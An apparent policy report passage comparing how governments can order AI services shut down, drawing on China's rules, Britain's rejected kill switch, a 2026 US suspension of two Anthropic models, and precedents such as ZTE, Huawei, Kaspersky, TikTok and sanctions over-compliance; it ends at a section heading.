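China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, give officials different powers depending on where the provider is. Under Article 21, officials can warn a provider and order it to correct a violation. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Under Article 20, if a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, notifies other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service.

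Article 14 also requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report to the authorities. In a more general emergency, the Cybersecurity Law allows officials to restrict network communications in a particular region with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Such a restriction would stop an AI service there along with almost everything else online.

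Chinese regulators have suspended small AI services. In 2024 the internet regulator in a district of Chongqing warned an AI writing website for generating banned content and made it suspend its text generator for 15 days. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products, including tools that digitally undress people in photographs or clone voices without consent. That total also counts milder action than suspension, so it is unclear how many services went offline. These cases look like ordinary content regulation. They show that Chinese officials can stop a service, but not how they would respond if one of the country's leading models turned out to be dangerous.

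### Britain's refusal

The British government has decided not to give itself an emergency power over AI systems, at least for now. Members of both houses of Parliament had tried to add one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause in the House of Commons with the support of 11 MPs and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that the centres use or deploy, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

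The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones put forward his own amendment in the House of Lords and called such a power a "vital safety net". *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) also reports the view that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology, because a government-controlled switch does not help a business whose AI supplier is abroad.

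The Cabinet Office rejected a call for a "kill switch" on 11 September 2026, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). This is largely right about Britain's position, because even if a British minister closed a data centre near London, the developer could serve the same users from one abroad.

It is less convincing as a reason to have no power at all. If an AI system were running an attack from British servers, a minister would want to be able to stop those servers even if copies existed elsewhere. The government may think existing powers, or those already in the bill, are enough. As introduced, the bill let ministers direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, to deal with threats to national security. But those directions concern the security of the organisation's own systems, and it isn't clear that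 a minister could use them to shut down a model that was working as its customer intended.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, later gave another reason for caution. He told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no one country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He was talking about AI legislation in general, and his argument is stronger against broad duties than against a last-resort power. A company might delay a British launch to avoid months of paperwork, but it seems less likely to stay away because a minister could shut down a local data centre in a catastrophe.

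A week earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The two positions are consistent if the government plans to wait for an international agreement, but in the meantime Britain has no dedicated power. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling in October to agree on how far its rules should go.

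### Ordering the developer or blocking at the border

A government can stop a model everywhere if the developer is based in its country, as the United States did in June, because its own prosecutors can enforce the penalties it threatens. The European Commission and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, can threaten a foreign developer's European revenue, but a developer that gives in normally withdraws the model only in Europe. China could likewise stop a DeepSeek model everywhere, but pressure on OpenAI would normally lead to a cutoff only in China.

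If the developer refuses, a government can turn to companies on its own territory, such as app stores, cloud companies and internet providers. Each controls only part of the traffic. An internet provider can block a chatbot's website, but a programmer who uses the same model through GitHub's Copilot connects to GitHub, whose servers contact the model and may be in another country. The provider would also have to identify and block every product built on the model, including Copilot. Users can also disguise their location with a VPN. A developer that cooperates can enforce the withdrawal much more effectively, because it sees every request and knows which customer sent it.

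The value of a local cutoff depends on where the harm comes from. Italy was worried about what ChatGPT did with the data of people in Italy, so blocking it there dealt with most of the problem. The United States was worried that someone would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems, which an attacker can do from any country where the model still works. If Italy alone had blocked Fable 5 in June, Italian hospitals would have been just as exposed to hackers in other countries, and Italian security teams would have lost a tool for finding the flaws first. Against this kind of danger, a government gains very little from acting alone if the developer is based elsewhere, and its best option is probably to persuade the developer's home government to act.

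The June order cut off users in Europe and Britain as completely as users in China, and none of their governments had the legal power to keep the models running.

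## How fast do ordered cutoffs take effect, and how long do they last?

A government can cut off a technology within hours when one company controls the supply, but the quickest orders have tended not to last. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect the same evening and ended 18 days later. Five earlier American cutoffs help explain why. Three stopped Chinese companies from getting American technology, and two targeted foreign products that Americans used. These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, and none involved an AI model, so any pattern among them is only suggestive.

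| Cutoff | Date of the order | When it took effect | When it ended | Price of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE export ban | 15 April 2018 | The same day; main operations had stopped by 9 May | 13 July 2018, after 89 days | $1 billion paid, $400 million in escrow, new leadership, ten years of outside monitoring |
| Huawei listing | 16 May 2019 | The same day for new business; up to 15 months later for support of existing equipment | No end date | None on offer |
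| Kaspersky ban | Signed 14 June 2024, announced 20 June | 20 July for new sales, 29 September for updates | No end date | None; the government rejected the company's proposals |
| TikTok law | 24 April 2024 | 19 January 2025, though the app went dark the evening before | Service returned after about 14 hours; the legal ban ended on 22 January 2026 | ByteDance cut its stake in the US business to 19.9% |
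| Chip-design software letters | 23 and 29 May 2025 | On receipt | 2 July 2025, after 34 to 40 days | Nothing public from the companies; probably part of a trade deal |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | The same evening | 30 June 2026, after 18 days | A new classifier, and promises about testing and reporting |

### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted in 2017 to 380 breaches of American export rules, including illegal shipments to Iran. The settlement included a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, which the government suspended as long as ZTE complied with the terms. ZTE told officials that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees over the breaches, but all but one of those employees had received their bonuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing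 Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

On 13 March 2018 the bureau told ZTE that it proposed to activate the ban. ZTE replied three days later, asking for time to finish an internal investigation and arguing that it would never have lied when the penalty "would effectively destroy the Company". The bureau activated the ban on 15 April, with immediate effect and no wind-down period.

The ban covered even common off-the-shelf parts, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). American companies made an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, and its phones would be of little use without them. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in its *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) that its "major operating activities" had ceased.

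The government lifted the ban on 13 July. By then ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, and replaced its whole board and senior leadership. It also had to accept a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department and answerable to it for ten years. The stated purpose was to "modify ZTE's behavior", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

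Trade policy probably played a part in the settlement too. Chinese officials had objected to the ban during trade talks in Beijing in early May, Zhang and Mcmorrow (2018) reported, and the settlement followed about five weeks later. Members of Congress from both parties supported legislation to reinstate the ban, according to Wiley Rein's *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018). Still, ZTE made large concessions to have the ban lifted, and many of them concerned the behaviour that had led to it.

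### The chip-design letters of 2025

The closest precedent for the order to Anthropic came in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security sent "is informed" letters to the three leading suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence and Siemens received theirs on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Cadence now needed a licence to supply its design software to anyone in China, or to a Chinese military user anywhere, because the bureau saw an unacceptable risk of diversion to military use. Synopsys (2025) suspended its quarterly and annual financial forecasts on the day it received its letter.

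In both 2025 and 2026, the bureau acted by private letter, cited a risk of foreign military use, and apparently did not accuse the suppliers of breaking any law. But the 2025 letters were much narrower. They concerned China, so the three companies could still serve customers almost everywhere else.

On 2 July the bureau withdrew the requirements, again by letter and with immediate effect. Siemens had restored full access by the next day, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025). Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence and Synopsys said they were working to restore access.

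None of the companies mentioned any new safeguard against military use. Design & Reuse's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025) suggests the reversal may have resulted from US-China trade talks in June. Trivium China (2025), which analyses Chinese policy, thought the ban looked more like a negotiating tactic because keeping it would have been so disruptive. Neither had confirmation from an official. If the government did see an unacceptable military risk on 23 May, it has never explained what made that risk acceptable 40 days later.

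### Huawei and Kaspersky

With Huawei, the US government announced an immediate ban and then delayed parts of it. On 16 May 2019 it put the Chinese telecommunications company and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive most American goods, software and technology. Four days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) gave suppliers 90 days in which they could keep maintaining Huawei networks and phones already in use, tell Huawei about security flaws, and work with it on technical standards for 5G.

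The government repeatedly extended the 90-day licence, which lasted almost 15 months, until 13 August 2020. It did so to give companies time to find other suppliers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). When the bureau asked for comments on a further extension, companies and trade groups warned that unpatched Huawei phones would expose their owners to hackers. The bureau let the licence lapse but kept a narrow permanent exemption for security work. At the same time, it tightened the ban by adding 38 Huawei affiliates and widening its control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

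The ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, was phased from the start. The US Commerce Department took almost three years to reach it after the Justice Department referred the case in August 2021. It issued a subpoena in May 2022 and a preliminary decision in October 2023, and then considered the company's written defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) banned new sales from 20 July 2024, and updates to existing customers' software from 29 September.

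Commerce allowed the extra ten weeks so that customers could find a replacement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). It did not penalise people who kept using the software after that, but warned that they did so at their own risk. Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July, before the September deadline, International Trade Insights (2024) reported.

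A wind-down period leaves people exposed to the danger that prompted the order. After US officials publicly announced their belief that the Russian government could use Kaspersky's software to spy on Americans or plant malicious code, they left the software fully working for 101 days. They could tolerate the delay because the danger was long-standing. Kaspersky had been in the American market for about two decades, and the government did not claim that an attack was imminent. A three-month wind-down would have been far too slow if officials had believed that someone would use a jailbroken model against a hospital that weekend.

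### TikTok's fourteen hours

Federal courts stopped President Trump's 2020 ban on the video app TikTok before it took effect (Medill on the Hill, 2025). Congress later took a slower route with a law of 24 April 2024, which gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, about nine months to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, two days before the deadline.

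TikTok shut itself down at about 10:30 pm on 18 January, according to Tom's Guide's *TikTok ban live updates*. This was perhaps unnecessary, because President Biden had already declined to enforce the ban on his last day in office. The next morning, a day before taking office, Trump posted that he would delay the ban and protect any company that had helped keep TikTok running. The app came back after about 14 hours, Rolling Stone India reported.

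Once in office, Trump ordered the attorney general "not to take any action" to enforce the law for 75 days, as quoted in *TikTok's Wild Weekend, Explained* (Shibu, 2025). Four more orders extended the delay to 22 January 2026. That day, ByteDance completed a deal that put the American business into a joint venture, of which it kept 19.9%, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). Americans went without the app for only one night and a morning, although the ban, passed by Congress and upheld by the Supreme Court, had been law for a year.

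### What sets the speed

A cutoff is faster when fewer companies have to act. Anthropic could stop most use of its two models by itself, and the cloud companies cut off the rest that evening. The ZTE ban applied to everyone who handled American parts. It took legal effect immediately, but ZTE took up to three and a half weeks to stop operating, presumably while it used up its stock of parts. Even when only three suppliers have to act, they may not all stop at once. Synopsys got its letter six days after its rivals, so for most of a week it could apparently sell Chinese customers software that the other two could not.

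The number of companies a service depends on also affects how fast it can return. TikTok depended on app stores and hosting companies, which the law threatened with penalties. Any essential provider could take the app down by refusing to serve it, but TikTok could return only if enough of them believed the government would not penalize them. ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025) reproduces a statement in which the company thanked Trump for giving its providers "the necessary clarity and assurance". A cloud company that hosts a withdrawn AI model would probably want similar assurance in writing before it switched the model back on.

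Speed also depends on whether the supplier still controls the product after selling it. Anthropic kept control because its models were hosted. Huawei's network equipment and phones were already in use, and the American suppliers bound by the listing could not switch them off. Those suppliers could only stop supporting the products, which would have left them running but less safe.

Antivirus software falls between the two. It runs on the customer's own computer, but its maker updates it constantly and can change almost anything on the machine. Without updates it keeps working but gradually stops recognising new viruses. Kaspersky avoided that by using its remote access to replace its software with a rival product, UltraAV, on nearly a million American computers shortly before the September deadline, according to SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*.

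SecurityWeek reported that many of the owners were alarmed to find a program they had never chosen, and asked online how to remove it. Point Wild, which bought the customer accounts, said in its *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) that emails about the change had gone out from 5 September and that the automatic switch kept people from being unprotected. The withdrawal was quick and nearly complete because Kaspersky could install software on Americans' machines without their noticing, which was also largely why the government had banned it.

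The time between an order and its effect does not include preparation time, which varied even more. The ZTE ban could follow within six weeks of the company's confession because ZTE had agreed to it a year earlier, as a suspended penalty. Officials did not have to invent a legal theory or decide what the ban should cover. With Fable 5, the administration went from a phone call to an order in about a day, then had to negotiate over what would satisfy it. An AI developer and a government could in principle agree on the terms of a suspended order beforehand, as ZTE and Commerce did, so that a later order would be quick and reasonably well thought out.

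### What ends a cutoff

ZTE's ban ended when the company complied with a list of demands, and the order to Anthropic ended in a loosely similar way. The chip-design letters look like the clearest case of a trade bargain. In all three cases, the government acted quickly, the ban immediately hurt a powerful company, and the officials who imposed it could remove it without asking many others. In ZTE's case, acting assistant secretary Richard Majauskas signed both the order that activated the ban and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

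Huawei's listing is harder to undo. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on the Entity List. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so any one department can keep Huawei listed. How long a cutoff lasts may depend more on the procedure for lifting it than on the size of the danger. The government said it sent the chip-design letters because of the risk of diversion to China's military, which is a serious danger, yet it dropped them within weeks.

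Even a cutoff with a firm legal basis lasts only while the officials in charge of enforcement want it to. Trump could not repeal the TikTok law, but he could decline to enforce it, which in practice was enough to end the cutoff.

No court ended any of the six cutoffs in the table. In Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, written shortly after the order to Anthropic, the defence analyst Vincent Carchidi gave two reasons to doubt that the order would survive: its improvised legal basis and its poor fit with the testing process that Trump had just ordered. He said that both depended on Anthropic going to court. Anthropic never did, and the order ended anyway. An immediate ban puts its target under pressure to settle within days, before a judge can do much. The TikTok law's nine-month wind-down was long enough for the case to reach the Supreme Court before anyone lost access.

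A cutoff can also lose its effect while still in force, because the target finds or builds a substitute. Huawei's phones had run on Google's Android operating system, and after the listing the company developed its own, HarmonyOS. By August 2023 more than 700 million devices used it, according to Huawei figures in Fortune (2024), though those versions could still run Android apps. Huawei then rebuilt the system without Android software, so every app needed a new version. The rebuilt system took ten months to reach its first 10 million devices, according to Yicai's *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million*.

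China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026) reported that the total for HarmonyOS 6 was more than 66 million by June 2026, and that a Huawei executive called it China's second-largest smartphone system. All these numbers come from Huawei. Even so, the listing clearly no longer gives the United States much control over the software on Huawei's phones in China. Huawei took years to get there, with a very large home market behind it, whereas a customer who loses one AI model can often switch to another the same day.

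### Is a safety order still a safety order if a government can trade it away?

A government that cuts off a product for safety is claiming that the danger is too great to accept. If it then restores the product in return for lower tariffs or a supply of minerals, either it misled everyone about the danger or it is now exposing people to that danger in exchange for something unrelated.

The damage carries over to the next order. A company that thinks the government really wants a concession has less reason to spend the first night fixing a flaw and more reason to look for allies and leverage. Other governments may assume that the alarm is a pretext, even when the danger is real. Officials may also start issuing safety orders to have something to bargain with. Dario Amodei seems to have had a related worry shortly before the order against his company. In an essay that Forecast International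 quotes, he supported a government power to block dangerous models but wanted safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

The case for making emergency orders easy to reverse is that officials who act within hours will sometimes be wrong, and a mistake does far less harm if they can undo it in two weeks than if they need a committee's unanimous consent. Officials may also be readier to act in a real emergency if they know they can back down. A ban that can end also gives its target a reason to improve. If the Commerce Department had kept its ban on ZTE until 2025, it would probably have put the company out of business, leaving nothing to reform. Instead, the department lifted the ban and got inspectors inside ZTE for ten years, plus a suspended ban that it could activate if the company broke the rules again.

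This supports reversing an order, but it is a poor defence of lifting one in exchange for concessions. Such a trade should be judged mainly by whether the concessions reduced the danger. ZTE's monitors plausibly did, while the $1 billion it paid was only a punishment. Anthropic's new classifier directly targeted the technique that had worried officials, even if the technique was never very dangerous. In the chip-design case, nothing the government is known to have received made it harder for China's military to use the software.

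TikTok is somewhere in the middle. In 2023, ByteDance had offered to store American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine its code. The final deal largely follows that offer, and the main difference is who owns the business, according to Fortune (2026). If Chinese ownership was the danger, the deal dealt with most of it. But the government let the app run under its old owner for a year while it negotiated, which is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the original law.

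A government can reasonably trade one security interest for another when its worry is a rival's relative strength. If China's military gains a little from better chip software and the United States gains more from something China gives up, an American government may sensibly accept the exchange. Bargaining makes much less sense when the product could help anyone do serious harm, because no tariff concession would make a model less useful to a person trying to spread a disease.

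When officials issue an order, they could also publish the conditions for lifting it. Italy's data-protection authority published such conditions for ChatGPT in 2023, twelve days after its order. In June 2026, Just Security urged the Commerce Department to publish the nature of the threat from Anthropic's models and the steps that would resolve it. The department could hardly have done so on the first evening, when it was still unsure what it wanted, but it had 18 days. Outsiders could then have checked whether Anthropic had met the conditions, and if the government had wanted to lift the order for some other reason, it would have had to do so openly.

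## Can a cutoff be aimed at only the people it is meant for?

A company can target a cutoff fairly well at a place or a named organisation, because it knows roughly where its users connect from and who pays for their access. Targeting a nationality is much harder, and targeting people with bad intentions is close to impossible.

### What the provider can see

Orders describe their targets in legal terms, such as a "foreign person", a company with Russian owners or a military end use. A provider sees an account name, an email address, a payment card and an IP address, which shows roughly where a device connects to the internet. None of these reveals citizenship, so a provider could mistake an American student in Paris for a foreigner or a French engineer in Chicago for an American.

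GitHub says in its guidance on trade controls that it uses sources including IP addresses and payment history to determine users' locations, and that it does not flag anyone by nationality. This works because US embargoes on places such as Crimea apply to anyone there. Even so, GitHub warns that traveling to an embargoed region may affect a user's account until they leave. The June order depended on nationality, which such data cannot show.

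Providers know even less about who uses business accounts. Thousands of people may send requests through one customer's API connection, and the provider may know only the customer. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign staff could reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent, so checking who logs in would not be enough.

### A worked example

Suppose a service has 100 million users and an order targets 2% of them. (All these numbers are invented.) The provider has a check that catches 99% of targets and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It misses 20,000 of the 2 million targets and wrongly cuts off 980,000 of the other 98 million users.

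About a third of the people who lose access are bystanders, even with a better check than most companies could build in an afternoon. If only one user in 10,000 is a target, the same check cuts off about 100 bystanders for every target it catches.

The provider also has to think about money. Suppose it makes $10 from each ordinary user while the order lasts, and can choose among this check, a stricter one that misses fewer targets but wrongly cuts off 10% of ordinary users, and a total shutdown.

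| Provider's choice | Targets who keep access | Other users cut off | Profit lost on those other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic check | 20,000 | 980,000 | $9.8 million |
| Stricter check | 2,000 | 9.8 million | $98 million |
| Total shutdown | 0 | 98 million | $980 million |

The provider's cheapest choice depends on the fine it expects for each target it misses, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Below $4,900, the basic check is cheapest. Between $4,900 and $441,000, the stricter check is cheapest, although it cuts off almost nine million more bystanders. Above $441,000, shutting down completely is cheapest.

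A provider with only the basic check would shut down much sooner, once the expected fine passed about $48,500. Preparing the stricter check in advance could therefore keep access open for 88 million people, even though that check is quite crude.

Real penalties are large enough to have this effect. Companies that serve people under US sanctions risk a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, a Justice Info article. If the provider in the example had only the basic check and faced a $1 million fine for each miss, it would do better to shut down once it expected to be fined for more than about one miss in 20.

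The example leaves out some reasons for restraint. Criminal penalties apply only to deliberate breaches, regulators don't fine companies for every mistake, and some customers who lose a service never come back. But it also leaves out how much executives fear prison, which weighs against restraint. And the provider doesn't bear bystanders' losses beyond the $10 unless they sue or leave.

Cutting off everyone can still be the right decision. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calling a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move". If any one of the 20,000 missed targets could cause a disaster, a 99% accurate check is not good enough, and a short shutdown may well be worth the disruption. This argument is strongest on the first evening and weakens as the provider and the government have more time to build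 a more precise cutoff.

### GitHub and Adobe

In July 2019 GitHub stopped users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from using paid accounts and private repositories (code projects that only invited people can see). Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, said the company had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law", GeekWire reported. That seems fair, since GitHub left public repositories open while some other companies blocked those countries entirely. GitHub explained in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that US embargoes generally forbid American companies to do business with anyone in the embargoed country, so most of the imprecision came from the government's rules.

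GitHub gave users little or no notice, however, and no chance to back up their work, according to *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* by IASGE, a research team that studies how academics use services like GitHub. GitHub believed the law did not allow it to let users download or delete their private projects. It did offer to make private projects permanently public, so a developer in Tehran could get private code back only by letting everyone see it.

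In January 2021 GitHub announced that it had a US government licence to offer all its services, free and paid, to developers in Iran (*Advancing developer freedom*, 2021). The licence still did not cover certain government officials or anyone the United States had sanctioned by name, so the restriction now fell mainly on people connected with the Iranian state.

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, seems to have gone further than the law required. In August 2019 President Trump signed an order blocking the property of the government of Venezuela. Two months later Adobe said it would deactivate every account in the country at the end of October, because the order prohibited almost all dealings with "entities and individuals in Venezuela". But as Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order (update)* (2019) pointed out, the order did not cover business with private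 citizens.

Adobe may have been unable to tell which of its subscribers worked for the Venezuelan state. It also seems to have been unsure what the order meant. The Register (2019) reported that Adobe first told customers the order prevented it from paying refunds, then promised refunds a few days later.

The accounts survived because the US government gave Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela. Adobe added 90 days of free service and said it would restore access within a week for anyone who had already lost it. Adobe may not have needed the licence. A company may ask for one because a government document protects it better than its own lawyers' opinion does.

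### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Over-compliance can also happen when the provider knows exactly who the target is. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Rosneft, the Russian oil company, owned 49.13% of Nayara, and a consortium that included Russian investors owned a similar share, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The EU named Nayara itself, so providers could identify it as a target even though a search for companies majority-owned by Rosneft would have missed it.

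Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within ten days of the sanctions. Nayara took Microsoft to court in Delhi and complained that it had relied solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the EU's rules, S&P Global reported. Nayara also argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the cutoff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

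EU sanctions bind European companies and business that takes place in the EU. Nayara, an Indian company, bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, so it could reasonably argue that the sanctions did not apply. Microsoft could have replied that part of the service depended on its European operations, though it is not known to have said so.

Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services on 30 July, just before the hearing (Rediff (2025)), and said it was still talking to the EU about "service continuity". Nothing suggests that the sanctions had changed. Microsoft had therefore either cut off a customer it could lawfully have served, or accepted a legal risk it had considered too great a few days earlier. Nayara withdrew its case, so no court decided which explanation was correct.

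Microsoft's suspension applied only to Nayara, the company the EU had named, but it also cut Nayara off from messages and files it had already stored with Microsoft. Nayara got basic email from the Indian company Rediff, which could not recover that data (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Nayara's Digital Tool Access After EU Sanctions*). A narrower suspension could have let Nayara read and copy its old files while blocking new work.

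### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

Microsoft responded that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated in June that the company had not cut off the court, but would not discuss how Khan lost his account, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The court did not comment either.

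These versions of events are compatible. Microsoft could have kept serving the court after Khan's email account was closed, and its statement does not make clear whether Microsoft or the court's administrators closed it. Who closed it affects how much blame Microsoft deserves, but Khan would presumably have kept his email if the United States had not sanctioned him.

Whoever closed the chief prosecutor's email account, the disconnection itself cut off only its target. The effects spread when contractors and charities cut back their work for the court because they feared that US authorities would go after them too, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Belshaw in *The International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor has lost access to his email*.

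By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven of the court's officials. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition that supports the court, told Justice Info that people still asked themselves every day what "material support" and "providing services" meant. The Dutch government was talking to the court's suppliers to "prevent overcompliance".

Despite these talks, ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September 2026 because of the risk of US sanctions, CNews (2026) reported. The United States announced sanctions on the court as a whole only in October (AFP's *US sanctions* (2026)), so ProcoliX withdrew before there was an order to comply with.

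### General licences

A government can reduce over-compliance by stating clearly what its order does not cover. A general licence does this without requiring anyone to apply or hand over personal information. For example, the US Treasury's General License D-2 permits various internet services for people in Iran. The Treasury expanded it during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini in 2022, and GitHub welcomed the change.

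Permission can come immediately or take years. GitHub needed two years to make its case for its own licence, Friedman said in Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). Adobe received its licence about three weeks after announcing the closures. The Treasury issued a licence on the same day it announced the sanctions on the ICC, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing a Dutch newspaper. That licence has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software.

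Permission came fastest when officials dealt with exemptions and restrictions together. But Sputnik's report describes the ICC exemption as a private arrangement, which limits its value because suppliers that don't know about an exemption will still be afraid.

A general licence for an AI model could exempt users in named allied countries. The provider could then sort users by location, which it can roughly determine, instead of by nationality. This would do little to stop a spy in Beijing who connects through London. Officials would also have to know which users are low-risk, and they may not know that on the first evening of an emergency.

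### Lists of approved users

A government can instead admit only people it has approved, as the Commerce Department did when it let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. This can work well for a specialist tool with a few hundred customers, but for a mass product it is little better than a shutdown. If the invented service with 100 million users reopened to a million approved people, 97 million harmless users would still have no access.

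The delay is moderate, since the Mythos 5 list took two weeks. Approval also favours organisations that officials already know, so a small security company may wait longer than a bank. Most of the loss of privacy falls on organisations, which have to tell the government that they use the product.

Lists work better if the approved organisation decides which of its own people get access. Microsoft reportedly reached a similar position after the dispute over Khan's email. According to heise online, citing the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide whether a sanctioned employee may use it.

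An employer knows far more about its staff than a cloud company, and usually already has their papers on file. The arrangement would also suit Microsoft, because it moves the legal risk to the customer. A provider could rely on it in an emergency only if the government had accepted it beforehand.

### Identity checks

To enforce an order based on nationality, a provider would have to ask users to prove theirs. A credit card or a selfie would not be enough. A foreign passport would not show that its holder was a foreign person under the June order, because the order did not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. The provider would have to collect passports, residence cards or similar papers from everyone who wanted to keep access. Many Americans have no passport, and some people would stop using the service rather than hand over such documents. Anyone who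 broke into the provider's records could also steal the identities of millions of people.

The provider can protect privacy better by asking for documents only from people it has already flagged. GitHub does something similar. Users who think it has restricted their accounts by mistake can appeal by sending "verification information". In the worked example, the provider would have to check about 3 million people instead of 100 million.

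Suppose the second check is also 99% accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's. It would restore access to all but 9,800 of the 980,000 bystanders, but it would also wrongly clear 19,800 targets, almost doubling the total missed to 39,800. Society could easily be better off with this trade. But a provider that is penalized for each missed target, and not for cutting off bystanders, has a strong incentive to refuse it unless the law protects companies that carry out reasonable checks in good faith.

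Appeals also take time. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 980,000 mistaken cases, they would need more than 160,000 hours. A provider could build an identity system in advance and have it ready within hours of an order, but it would then have collected sensitive documents for an order that might never come.

### Limits on single capabilities

A provider can avoid sorting people by blocking the dangerous function for everyone. GitHub did something similar in embargoed regions, where it closed private projects but left public ones open. An AI developer can use classifiers to refuse certain kinds of requests and answer the rest.

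Classifiers make the same two kinds of error as checks on users. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to plan a cyberattack, and the classifier is 99% accurate on both dangerous and harmless requests. It will block about 100 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. Wrongly blocking a request does much less damage than wrongly rejecting a user, though, because the person loses one answer instead of the whole service. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users already found Fable 5's safeguards too broad.

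This approach also reduces privacy, since software has to read every request. Anthropic admitted that its 30-day storage of Fable 5 data "carries real costs for us with customers". A bank or a law firm may mind having its requests read and stored more than it minds uploading a passport once.

A capability limit that the developer has already built can take effect almost immediately, but a new one takes longer. Eighteen days after the order, Anthropic had a new classifier for the technique in Amazon's report, and the government was satisfied with it. Attackers' requests are also hard to separate from defenders' when both want to find the same flaw. A capability limit therefore works best for a narrow function that few people legitimately need. Such a limit would not have complied with the June letter, because Lutnick had restricted the two models by name, regardless of what users wanted to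 ask them.

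## What harm do cutoffs do to people who are not their target?

AI cutoffs have done little measured harm to bystanders so far, but no government has yet cut off a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for years. The measurements come from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in April 2023 and the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. Most claims of wider harm, such as damage to cyber defence or to trust in American suppliers, are predictions.

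### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

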